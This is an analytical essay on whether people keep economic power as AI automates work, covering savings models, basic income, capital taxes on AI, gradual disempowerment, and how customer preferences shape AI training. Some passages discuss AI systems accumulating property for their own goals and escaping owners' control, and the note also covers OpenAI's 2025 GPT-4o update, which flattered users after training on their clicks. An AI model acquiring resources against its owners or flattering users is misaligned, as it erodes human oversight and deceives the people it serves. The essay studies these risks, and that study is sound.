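Suppose that output is 100. Workers receive half of it and save 10 per cent of their income, which is 5. The owners of capital and AI receive the other half and save 30 per cent, which is 15. If automation requires an investment of 18 a year, it cannot continue without the workers' savings.

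Suppose firms now automate more jobs but do it badly, so that output falls to 98 while the owners' income rises to 60. The owners save 18, which is just enough if the required investment has not changed. The economy is slightly poorer, but automation can now pay for itself because more of the income goes to the owners, who save a lot. Workers still earn 38, so breakaway can happen long before human work disappears.

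Investors who expect wages to shrink may start relying less on workers' savings even earlier, while those savings are still worth using. This follows from Edhan and Hellman's assumptions that workers' savings cost extra to raise and that changing the source of finance takes time and effort. The model gives no dates and takes the required pace of automation as given.

A basic income would do little to prolong this role, because people who need it to live can save very little of it. Workers who bought shares before breakaway would still own them afterwards and would then matter as owners.

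Premise 3 is still plausible. An insurer will sell a policy to anyone who can pay more than it costs to provide, whether the money comes from wages, dividends or a basic income. But it has little reason to pay a tax so that its customers can afford the policy. Firms don't need people to have money, even though they can serve those who do, so most of the pressure for a basic income would have to come from its recipients.

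## If people have money to spend, does production follow their wishes?

Premise 4 is that firms make what people with money want. McAllester gives the clearest argument for it, using a fully automated economy in which people's only role is to buy things. The argument works as long as people are the only final buyers, and most of the disagreement is about whether that would remain true.

### Purchases as votes

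The economy in McAllester's model runs many production processes. One might turn ore into steel, for example, and another might turn steel into bicycles. The economy starts with a supply of natural resources and cannot use more of anything than it has. Whatever reaches consumers sells at the price at which they buy exactly the amount on offer. The aim is to run each process at the rate that maximises

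value of consumption = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …,

where x is the amount of each good that reaches consumers and p is its price.

A planner who tried to do this would find it hard to tell whether bicycles are a good use of steel, because consumers don't buy raw steel and so it has no price. In 1939, the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich solved this problem with what economists now call shadow prices. The shadow price of steel is the value of the extra consumer goods that the economy could make with one more unit of it.

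Suppose steel is the only scarce input. A bicycle takes 10 kilograms of it and sells for $100, while a kettle takes 1 kilogram and sells for $10. An extra kilogram adds $10 worth of goods either way, so the shadow price of steel is $10. If firms paid that price, bicycle and kettle makers would just break even. A steel umbrella takes 2 kilograms and would sell for only $12, so its maker would lose $8. A planner wouldn't make umbrellas either, because the same steel makes two kettles worth $20.

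Kantorovich showed that profit-seeking firms and a planner agree in general. No small change in production can raise the value of consumption if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Firms that expand when they see a profit and cut back when they make a loss will therefore stop adjusting only at a point the planner would also accept.

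Now suppose people cycle less and drink more tea. The price of a kettle rises to $15 and the price of a bicycle falls to $80. With steel still at $10, a kettle maker gains $5 on each kettle and a bicycle maker loses $20 on each bicycle. Steel moves from bicycles to kettles until a bicycle again costs ten times as much as a kettle. Production has changed because people's wishes changed, so they are economically relevant as buyers even though none of them works.

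Kantorovich's result rules out only small improvements, so a large reorganisation might still serve people better. The model also assumes that consumers place no value on anything firms don't yet sell them. If firms followed the model's signals mechanically, factories could use electric motors for years without anyone discovering that people would like them on their bicycles. Real firms discover such things by guessing, and often lose money doing so.

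### Who has the votes

In the example, the whole price of a bicycle goes to whoever owns the steel. More generally, nobody in the model earns wages and every process breaks even, so all income goes to the owners of natural resources. (In a more realistic economy, the owners of machines would receive much of it.) Production therefore follows the resource owners' wishes, and other people's wishes affect it only if someone gives them money.

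Suppose one owner receives 90 of 100 units of income, and 99 other people share the remaining 10. The government takes half of the owner's income and divides it equally among all 100 people, so each gets 0.45 units.

| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's income | 90 | 45.45 |
| Income of each other person | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Income of the 99 others together | 10 | 54.55 |

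If everyone spends all of their income, the others' share of spending rises from 10 to about 55 per cent. Builders who were working on the owner's next mansion now have a reason to build flats. The owner still spends about 80 times as much as any other person, down from almost 900 times.

Someone that rich would probably not spend all her income. If the owner spends a fifth of it on herself and invests the rest, the others account for 36 per cent of consumer spending before the tax and 86 per cent after it. But investment falls from 72 units to 36, so the economy grows more slowly and later payments are smaller than they could have been.

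Spending is also a poor guide to need. McAllester points out that people's health differs. Even if incomes were equal, someone who needs dialysis would have to spend money on treatment that her neighbour could spend on holidays. A public health service would help her more than a slightly larger basic income for everyone.

### Buyers other than people

Every final buyer in this model is a person. If AI systems had their own money and wanted computing power for their own purposes, Kantorovich's result would apply to their purchases too, and firms would build data centres for them for the same reason they made more kettles.

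*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy could drift in this direction. The paper gives two reasons why the economy now serves people. They steer it deliberately when they boycott companies, go on strike or refuse to work in industries they dislike, and it cannot run without them. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all worked to produce it, and because her own useful work gives her the money to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because they have never seen an economy without it.

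A basic income would restore some of people's influence over companies. Recipients could still choose what to buy and which companies to boycott. But they could not strike, and a tobacco company that had trouble finding staff could use AI instead.

Competition would also push firms to hand decisions over to AI. A company whose managers check every purchase and investment is slower than one that leaves those decisions to AI. Most of the rules and taxes that come with employing people so far do not apply to AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate those jobs.

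People can hand over decisions without losing their influence. A pension saver lets a fund manager choose her shares, but she can still move her money elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost the practical ability to challenge decisions and change the goals and rules of AI activity, and have no realistic way to regain it.

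Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps thanks to a basic income, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Nearly all activity might eventually consist of AI systems building computers and running calculations that no person understands or has any use for. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities in an economy that looks rich.

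### How AI systems could come to own things

*Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that, under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital could become essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. *Dos Capital* replies by asking why we should expect people to keep owning the capital at all. The argument that people will be disempowered depends on the answer, because AI systems can outbid people only if those systems have their own money or control someone else's.

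A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that the world has long had rich people who live well without contributing work or thought. But they own property, whereas people on a basic income would depend on the state for money.

One of the paper's authors says in the same discussion that shareholders, and even many chief executives, understand little of what goes on in their companies. A sceptic replies that shareholders still get most of the surplus. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that competition may force owners to let AI run their businesses unsupervised but does not force them to give up the profits. Davidson adds that if AI systems did earn wages, those wages might fall to bare running costs, because it would be quick to build more computers to run competing systems.

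In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is much less confident that owners would stay in control. Mowshowitz expects owners to give AI systems a goal and the resources to pursue it, then let them operate freely, because owners who keep interfering will lose to rivals who don't. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that AI systems would ever unite against people, since Chinese and American systems seem unlikely to cooperate much. Mowshowitz answers that they would not need to unite, because competition among AI systems might protect people no more than competition among people protects monkeys.

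Davidson is right that competition rewards owners for delegating, not for giving their property away. A landlord who never visits her buildings still collects the rent, but if she cannot follow the accounts, she has to rely on her manager's honesty. Much of the dispute depends on whether AI systems would reliably act for their owners. Even if they did, Davidson thinks everyone could conceivably lose power, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than a few people ending up with nearly all of it.

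*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) cites landowning aristocrats as a warning. They entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Much of the growth was in new industries, which outsiders often started with small sums, and landowners had no simple way to buy a share of all of them. If AI systems similarly gained 1 per cent of people's remaining share of the economy in each round of investment, and kept it, people would own only half of the economy after 69 rounds. Fast growth would shorten each round.

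One weakness of the comparison is that AI systems cannot legally own factories, as industrialists could. The essay also concedes that companies have little direct reason to build AI that works for itself. And people's share of wealth keeps falling only if none of what they lose is returned to them. If a tax returned 4 per cent of AI systems' wealth to people in each round, and everyone's wealth otherwise grew at the same rate, people's share would settle at 80 per cent. In each round they would then lose 1 per cent of their 80 and get back 4 per cent of the AI systems' 20, both of which equal 0.8.

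Some would not mind if people's share fell. Matthew Barnett argues in a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a peaceful loss of relative power could even be good, since people do not generally think the decline of the aristocracy was bad. But an aristocrat's grandchildren could take jobs in the new economy, and most people would not have that option in an economy of AI systems.

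### Two economies on one planet

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec and colleagues explore what would happen if AI systems acquired property. Companies might give them control of the proceeds in order to compete, the law might recognise them as persons, or they could act through human front men. People and AI systems would then both build up capital, and if the AI systems' capital kept growing faster, people's share of the total would shrink towards zero.

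Suppose the human economy starts at 100 units and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the AI economy starts at 1 unit and grows by 20 per cent. The AI economy overtakes the human one after 28 years. After 50 years, people are 2.7 times as rich as at the start but have only 3 per cent of the combined economy. Inequality among people might even fall, because no person would own the fastest-growing fortunes.

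That would sound more tolerable if the two economies didn't have to share the same land, energy and minerals. If there were 100 plots of land, for example, they would go to whoever paid the most.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People's spending on land | 90 | 180 |
| AI systems' spending on land | 10 | 810 |
| Price of a plot | 1 | 9.9 |
| Plots that people get | 90 | 18 |

People could spend twice as much as before and still get only a fifth of the land, because a buyer's share of anything in fixed supply depends on what everyone else can pay. In this way, relative disempowerment can become absolute disempowerment. By contrast, AI could make more films whenever demand rose, so Kulveit and colleagues expect entertainment and virtual worlds to be abundant even if goods that need a lot of land or energy become unaffordable. They also worry that firms might stop maintaining the supply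 chains people need once other customers become more profitable.

A commenter in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion replies that keeping people alive is cheap, because feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world GDP and that share should fall as the economy grows. Someone else answers that being fed is a low standard, and that living as comfortably as today would take about all of today's GDP. The share needed for food also might not fall much. If competition for land made food prices rise as fast as the economy grew, feeding everyone would still cost 1 per cent of GDP.

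Even so, 1 per cent is a small expense for an enormous economy. The harder problem is deciding who would pay it. The same person who called food a low bar points out that investors would prefer a company that spends nothing on supporting people to one that contributes. A tax on every company would remove the advantage of not contributing, at least where the government can collect it.

### A tax on capital that AI owns

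In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, the government has to tax AI capital directly. AI owns all the capital, and each year the government decides how much to take for people and how much to leave to grow, a task they compare to a harvest. This stage could arise if AI systems accumulated resources for their own goals, or if a few owners already had everything they wanted and let their AI companies reinvest nearly all they earned.

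Each year, AI first spends part of its gross output on its own goals. The government cannot tax this part, and people get no benefit from it. The government then takes a fraction τ (tau) of the rest for people, and what is left becomes next year's capital.

How much an AI system spends depends on its patience, which is measured by a discount factor. A discount factor of 0.96 means that a 1 per cent gain next year counts 96 per cent as much as a 1 per cent gain this year. An AI system with that discount factor spends 4 per cent of gross output and saves the rest. In the model, it does so at any tax rate, because a tax makes saving less rewarding but also leaves the AI system poorer, and the two effects cancel out.

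A higher tax gives people more of each harvest but leaves less capital for the next one. If the first year is year 0, people's income in year t is proportional to

τ × (1 − τ)^t.

The government wants to make people as well off as possible over time. It gives year t a weight of β^t, where β (beta) is people's own discount factor. Korinek and Lockwood assume that equal percentage increases in income are equally valuable, which means using the logarithm of income. Adding up all the years, the part that depends on the tax rate is

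ln τ ÷ (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)²,

and this is largest when

τ = 1 − β.

The best tax rate is therefore one minus the human discount factor, regardless of the technology or how patient the AI system is. People take the same fraction of the harvest as they would if they owned the capital themselves. If people and the AI system both have a discount factor of 0.96, the tax rate is 4 per cent.

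| Use of 100 units of gross output | Units |
|---|---|
| AI's own goals | 4.00 |
| People, who receive 4 per cent of the remaining 96 | 3.84 |
| Reinvestment | 92.16 |

People's 3.8 per cent share looks tiny partly because gross output here includes capital that has not worn out. If it took 80 units of capital to produce the 100 units of output, only 20 units are new, and people receive 19 per cent of those. Capital grows from 80 to about 92 units, or 15 per cent a year, and people's income grows at the same rate.

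People's incomes would double every five years, but they would receive less than a fifth of new output. The human share of demand in the United States is now at least 85 per cent. So even a tax that worked perfectly would leave people relatively disempowered, although production would still follow their wishes within their own share.

If a non-profit or a government ran the AI system purely for people's benefit, the system would spend nothing on its own goals. People would then receive 4 of the 100 units, and the other 96 would grow for their later use.

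The 4 per cent rate depends on how people value future wealth. Korinek and Lockwood also consider people for whom extra income loses its value more quickly as they get richer. These people would rather take more now, since they will be much richer later, so the best rate rises to about 11 per cent. Growth then falls from 15 to about 7 per cent a year. For about the first 14 years, people receive more than they would under the 4 per cent tax, and after that they receive less.

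The model assumes that the government can collect the tax. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz asks how the government would tell AI's income from people's when most people would be acting on AI advice and could disguise the source of the money. A tax on all capital, whoever owned it, would avoid this problem but would also tax people's savings.

### A fixed payment or a fixed share

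With a constant tax rate, people in this model receive 3.84 per cent of gross output every year, however large the economy becomes. The basic income of $12,000 per American adult, if fixed in dollars, would start at about a tenth of GDP, but that share would fall every year if the economy grew by 20 per cent a year while prices and population stayed the same.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
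|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 619 | 3,834 |
| $12,000 payment as a share of the economy | 10 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| Payment needed to keep a 10 per cent share | $12,000 | $74,000 | $460,000 |

The fixed payment loses five sixths of its share in ten years. At 2 per cent growth, the same loss would take about 92 years, so a mistake that hardly matters today could matter a great deal in a fast-growing economy.

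Raising the payment in line with consumer prices would protect what recipients can buy on average, but their share of the economy would still shrink just as fast. And if films became almost free while rents soared, the price index might barely move, so a recipient whose payment kept up with it could still lose her flat.

A payment tied to total output would keep its share of output as the economy grew. So would a payment funded by revenue set aside from a constant-rate tax, as long as what was taxed grew as fast as the economy. A token tax might not meet that condition, because its revenue could shrink as a share of output once AI software became abundant.

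If the payment were set as a percentage of output, a legislature could still cut the percentage, but recipients would not have to win a sixfold increase every decade to keep their share of the economy.

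## How do customers' wishes get into AI training?

An AI developer sells the same few models to all its customers, so to serve them better it usually has to train a model to behave differently. Premise 5, that AI developers train their systems to do what people want, therefore depends on how customers' wishes influence training.

Training has two broad stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It then has a lot of information but is an unreliable assistant. If someone asks it how to appeal a rejected insurance claim, it may produce a list of similar questions, because such lists are common online. The developer then trains it further to give good answers. Customers' wishes mostly enter training at this second stage.

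### From comparisons to a reward

Preference data are records of which AI answers people prefer. Suppose the model writes two replies to the question about the insurance appeal. Reply A explains the steps in plain language, and reply B quotes the policy at length. A person reads both and picks one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices.

People cannot judge every answer the model will ever write, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict what they would choose. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, which comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

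probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73 per cent. With equal scores it is 50 per cent, and with a gap of 3 it is 95 per cent. The developer works backwards from the choices to the scores, so if 73 of 100 people picked A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

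The main model then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for unusual text. If k is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r ÷ k).

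Suppose the model used to write A and B equally often. If k is 1, it will now write A 73 per cent of the time, which matches how people chose. If k is 0.25, it will write A 98 per cent of the time. A style that 27 per cent of people prefer then almost disappears, whereas a shop with the same customers would probably stock both products. (Users can still ask for the other style, if they know that it exists.)

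Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2022 how much this training can improve a model. People preferred the answers of a model that had this training and 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion but no such training. About 40 contractors made the comparisons, and they agreed with one another a little less than three quarters of the time.

### The people who do the comparing

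Those contractors were not OpenAI's customers. They followed OpenAI's instructions, and OpenAI chose most of the questions they saw. Each comparison counts equally regardless of the person's wealth, so in this respect preference data are more democratic than purchases. But a developer that wants to sell to law firms can collect more comparisons about contracts, in which case customers' money affects which wishes it asks about.

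An industry has grown up to supply this work, and much of the work has moved from low-paid workers to experts. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. By October 2025 Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, said it was paying them more than $85 an hour on average. Surge AI, a competitor, reportedly had over $1 billion in revenue in 2024, and in 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, another supplier.

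Experts became more valuable because models improved. Almost anyone can say which of two birthday poems is nicer, but finding the mistake in a tax memo takes a tax lawyer. Many experts now write tasks and marking schemes as well as compare answers. A doctor who writes a marking scheme for hospital discharge letters decides what patients need to know, which may differ from what patients would ask for.

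AI systems also do some of the judging. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare answers according to a list of written principles, and used its choices to train another model to be less harmful. They still used people's choices to make it helpful. Lee and colleagues at Google found in 2023 that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback for training a model to summarise text, at around a tenth of the cost.

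The large developers do not publish what share of their comparisons still comes from people. Judging by what suppliers such as Mercor charge, AI feedback seems to have replaced routine rating more than expert judgement. Where it replaces people, the principles that the developer writes matter more. Customers may approve of those principles. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic says businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

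### Tasks that a computer can mark

For some work, nobody needs to judge the answer. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether new software passes its tests, and training can reward the model whenever it succeeds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model this way on mathematics, code and similar problems, and released it in January 2025. That training raised the model's score on a hard American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent without people comparing its answers.

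People's wishes affect this kind of training by influencing which tasks developers choose. Businesses pay a lot for AI that writes software, and software is unusually easy to test, so developers have two reasons to train for it. Comforting someone after a bereavement is much harder to grade automatically. A developer may therefore make faster progress on what an insurer's software department wants than on what its bereaved policyholders want, even if both would pay the same.

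### What customers reveal by using and paying

Tests on live users bring customers' behaviour into the process without customers having to complain or even know what has changed. Suppose a developer gives a new version of its chatbot to 100,000 randomly chosen subscribers and leaves another 100,000 with the old one. If 90.4 per cent of the first group renew and 90.0 per cent of the second, the gap is only 400 people, but it is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer then releases the new version.

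Developers can also include users' reactions directly in the reward used to train a model. In 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training an update to ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering.

Individuals and businesses influence training in different ways. OpenAI and Anthropic train on many individuals' chats unless the user opts out, but by default they do not train on what business customers send them. A large business can instead explain what it wants to a sales team that has good reason to listen.

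Sales figures arrive quickly but are hard to interpret. Azhar (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. If customers disliked a new model, revenue would soon show it. But one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, according to a consultant cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). And Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. It is hard to tell from either event whether the model gave good answers.

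Complaints about cost may have had more effect. In June 2026 Axios reported that companies were resisting their AI bills and that some might switch to cheaper models. By October Anthropic was telling investors that its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic had its own reason to want an efficient model, because it was renting extra computers at high short-term prices. Still, the outcome is roughly what premise 5 predicts.

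A contract can state more exactly what a customer wants. OpenAI now lets some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support query, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. This gives OpenAI a direct financial reason to train for completed tasks, but someone has to define "completed". If a query counts as handled when the caller hangs up without asking for a human, a caller who gives up counts as a success. Only the business that signs the contract, not the caller, can renegotiate the definition with OpenAI.

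### Whose money is it?

At the start of 2026, individuals provided about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and businesses about 40 per cent. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses were providing more than half by August. The figures come from IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. OpenAI had expected the two groups to contribute equally only at the end of the year.

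| Developer | Individuals | Businesses | Advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Under half | Over half | Has tested adverts in ChatGPT's free and cheapest versions |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | 21 per cent from subscriptions, including some that businesses buy | 79 per cent from charges for usage, mostly to businesses | None |
| Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2025 | About 12 per cent from subscriptions, app sales and devices | About 15 per cent from cloud services | About 73 per cent |

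Alphabet's figures cover the whole company, because its accounts do not separate out its Gemini models. The figures for Anthropic are from Sacra.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated among large customers. A little over 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). About 250 spent more than $10 million each (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The 11,900 brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. On average, each large customer spent about $2.2 million and each small one about $230, a ratio of nearly 10,000 to one. The five largest customers paid about $8 billion in nine months, not much less than the 40 million smaller customers paid in a year.

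Forty million people can still have a great deal of influence if they want similar things, and $9 billion is worth competing for. But they affect the company mainly through averages, whereas each of the five largest customers can ask for a change and threaten to leave.

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in December 2026 that the company's main goal was now "time-discounted revenue". This measure counts future sales but gives more weight to those that come sooner. The number of weekly users, about 1.2 billion, became less important. OpenAI is keeping the free version, but *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying that the company will "sometimes build for people and companies who can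 pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone.

Free users still have some commercial value because they supply data, they may pay later, and advertisers will pay to reach them. Earlier in the autumn, Brockman had called ChatGPT's billion users an investment that would gain value as models improved, according to 卜's Chinese summary of an interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*.

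Advertisers prefer an audience with money to spend, so a basic income would make recipients more valuable to them even if the recipients never bought a subscription. Advertisers would also be a second group of customers, whose wishes differ from those of users. When a user asks for a quiet hotel, for example, a hotel chain that pays for an advert wants her to choose one of its own, even if another would suit her better.

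A developer can also turn money down. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. Enforcing those terms means losing some of that revenue. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. That duty covers people who buy nothing, but the directors decide how much weight to give their interests.

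### How a patient's wish reaches a developer

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue now comes from businesses, but those businesses buy AI to provide what their own customers want. Economists call this derived demand. For example, a hospital uses AI to write discharge letters because patients need treatment, and if patients stopped coming, it would buy fewer tokens.

Derived demand conveys how much of a product people want more reliably than which qualities they want in it. Suppose a hospital can choose between a model that costs $1 million a year and one that costs $1.2 million but writes clearer letters to patients. If the clearer letters attract 50 more patients, each worth $5,000 to the hospital after other costs, the hospital gains $250,000. That is more than the extra $200,000 the better model costs, so the hospital buys it. If most patients have no other hospital nearby, the letters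 might attract only ten more. The hospital would then gain only $50,000, so it would buy the cheaper model. The developer would conclude that hospitals want low prices, although the patients wanted clear letters just as much in both cases.

Whether the patient's wish is met therefore depends on whether she can notice the difference and go elsewhere. It is also more likely to be met when the business wants the same thing. The consulting firm PwC reported that AI had cut one process for assessing insurance applications from ten weeks to ten days, according to Sacra. Faster assessment saves the insurer money and gets the applicant an answer sooner.

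In other cases, the buyers are on opposite sides. Many American insurers require hospitals to get approval before giving certain treatments. A hospital may buy AI to write requests and appeals, while the insurer buys AI to assess them. A developer that sells to both has reason to make its model good at both jobs. Whether the patient is treated may then depend on the approval rules, since both sides have the same model.

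The link between customers' wishes and AI training weakens further when firms serve other firms. Suppose the hospital buys its letter-writing system from a software company, which rents the model from a developer. Patients want letters they can understand. The hospital asks the software company for letters that draw fewer complaints, and the software company asks the developer for a lower price per letter. Each request is reasonable, but the developer never hears that patients struggled with the medical terms.

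AI agents that choose which model to use for a task are another buyer that may not have information about what the patient wants. They can compare prices and success rates in seconds, which could make developers compete harder. But an agent acts on the goal it was given, so if the hospital told it to find the cheapest model that gets the diagnosis right, it would ignore how clearly each model writes.

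People also don't see much of the work that agents do. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 10,000 hours to read that much text. People can judge what such a search finds, but they could not rate most of the steps, so the training for those steps has to rely on automatic checks or on other AI systems. If AI systems one day bought things for themselves, no person would be the final customer.

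Patients can also bypass the hospital and use AI directly. 卜 quotes Brockman as saying that 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health. Their clicks and complaints go directly to OpenAI, and so would their money if they could afford a better version.

### What would a basic income add?

If recipients of the $12,000 basic income spent 1 per cent of the $3.2 trillion total on AI services, developers would take in $32 billion a year. That is $120 a year from each adult, or $10 a month, half the price of Claude's cheapest monthly subscription.

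This would be a large sum for today's industry. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, and Sacra estimates Anthropic's at $80 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Suppose individuals provide half of OpenAI's revenue, which is probably too high an estimate now, and all of Anthropic's subscription revenue, which is 21 per cent of its total. Suppose also that the two companies receive all of the recipients' spending.

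| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Today | With the recipients' $32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| From individuals | $42 billion | $74 billion |
| From businesses | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| Individuals' share | 32 per cent | 46 per cent |

A developer would have good reason to compete for that money. It might improve its cheap subscriptions, train its models to help with benefit forms and tenancy disputes, and show fewer adverts to people who could now afford to pay. Recipients would not need to organise, because the developer would learn what they liked from live tests and renewal figures.

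The table exaggerates the change, however, because many recipients already pay for AI out of their wages. If the basic income only replaced those wages, it would preserve revenue that developers would otherwise lose, and individuals' share would not rise. And if a tax on developers paid for the whole basic income, developers would get back one cent in direct sales for every dollar of tax.

Even if people on a basic income would spend more in total than an insurer, a developer short of computing power would serve the insurer first if it paid more per hour of computing, say $5 rather than $3. Once the developer had spare capacity, it would serve both. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, reports that OpenAI's staff must now weigh every project by its direct effect on revenue. A project for people who can spend $10 a month would therefore have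 to attract a great many of them.

Automation would also shrink the recipients' share of sales. If developers' sales to businesses reached $2.7 trillion a year, as in the earlier example of full automation, the recipients' $32 billion would be little more than 1 per cent of all sales. To keep their share at 46 per cent, they would have to spend about $2.3 trillion, or more than 70 per cent of the basic income.

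Most of recipients' influence would therefore have to come from the other 99 per cent of their spending. If the landlords, shops and insurers they paid spent 5 per cent of that money on AI, developers would get a further $158 billion, five times what recipients paid them directly. A recipient who wanted AI to handle insurance claims more fairly might achieve more by changing insurers than by cancelling her chatbot subscription, provided she could tell which insurer's AI was fairer.

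## Does commercial pressure produce AI that serves people well?

If policyholders leave an insurer because its AI handles claims unfairly, the AI's developer gains a reason to make the model fairer. Premise 5 also requires that the model actually become fairer, not just better at pleasing whoever judges it.

### Why selling AI should improve it

Businesses lose money when AI is unreliable. Suppose an insurer's AI makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 claims, each costing $500 to fix, and a rival model makes five. The better model saves $7,500 per 1,000 claims, so the insurer would pay up to $7.50 more per claim for it. It would also pay for a model that follows instructions, because it can't leave claims to one that doesn't. In these respects, an insurer wants much the same from AI as people who worry about AI safety do.

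Individuals seem to like newer models better too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave people either GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, or the newer GPT-5.2, without telling them which. Participants found GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again for a later task.

Users' reactions can also change a product within days. That happened twice with GPT-4o in 2025, although the first time users' clicks had helped cause the problem.

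### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving the model's memory of its users and fresher data. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but clicks can also favour answers that agree with the user.

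OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and in a live test a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It decided to go with the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for flattery and to let bad behaviour block a release even when live tests looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

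The live test had correctly measured what people liked at first, and so it favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that old conversations continued with GPT-5. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering April version of GPT-4o, but many people still found GPT-4o warmer than GPT-5.

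Some users had used GPT-4o for creative writing, role-play or emotional support. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that other users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions.

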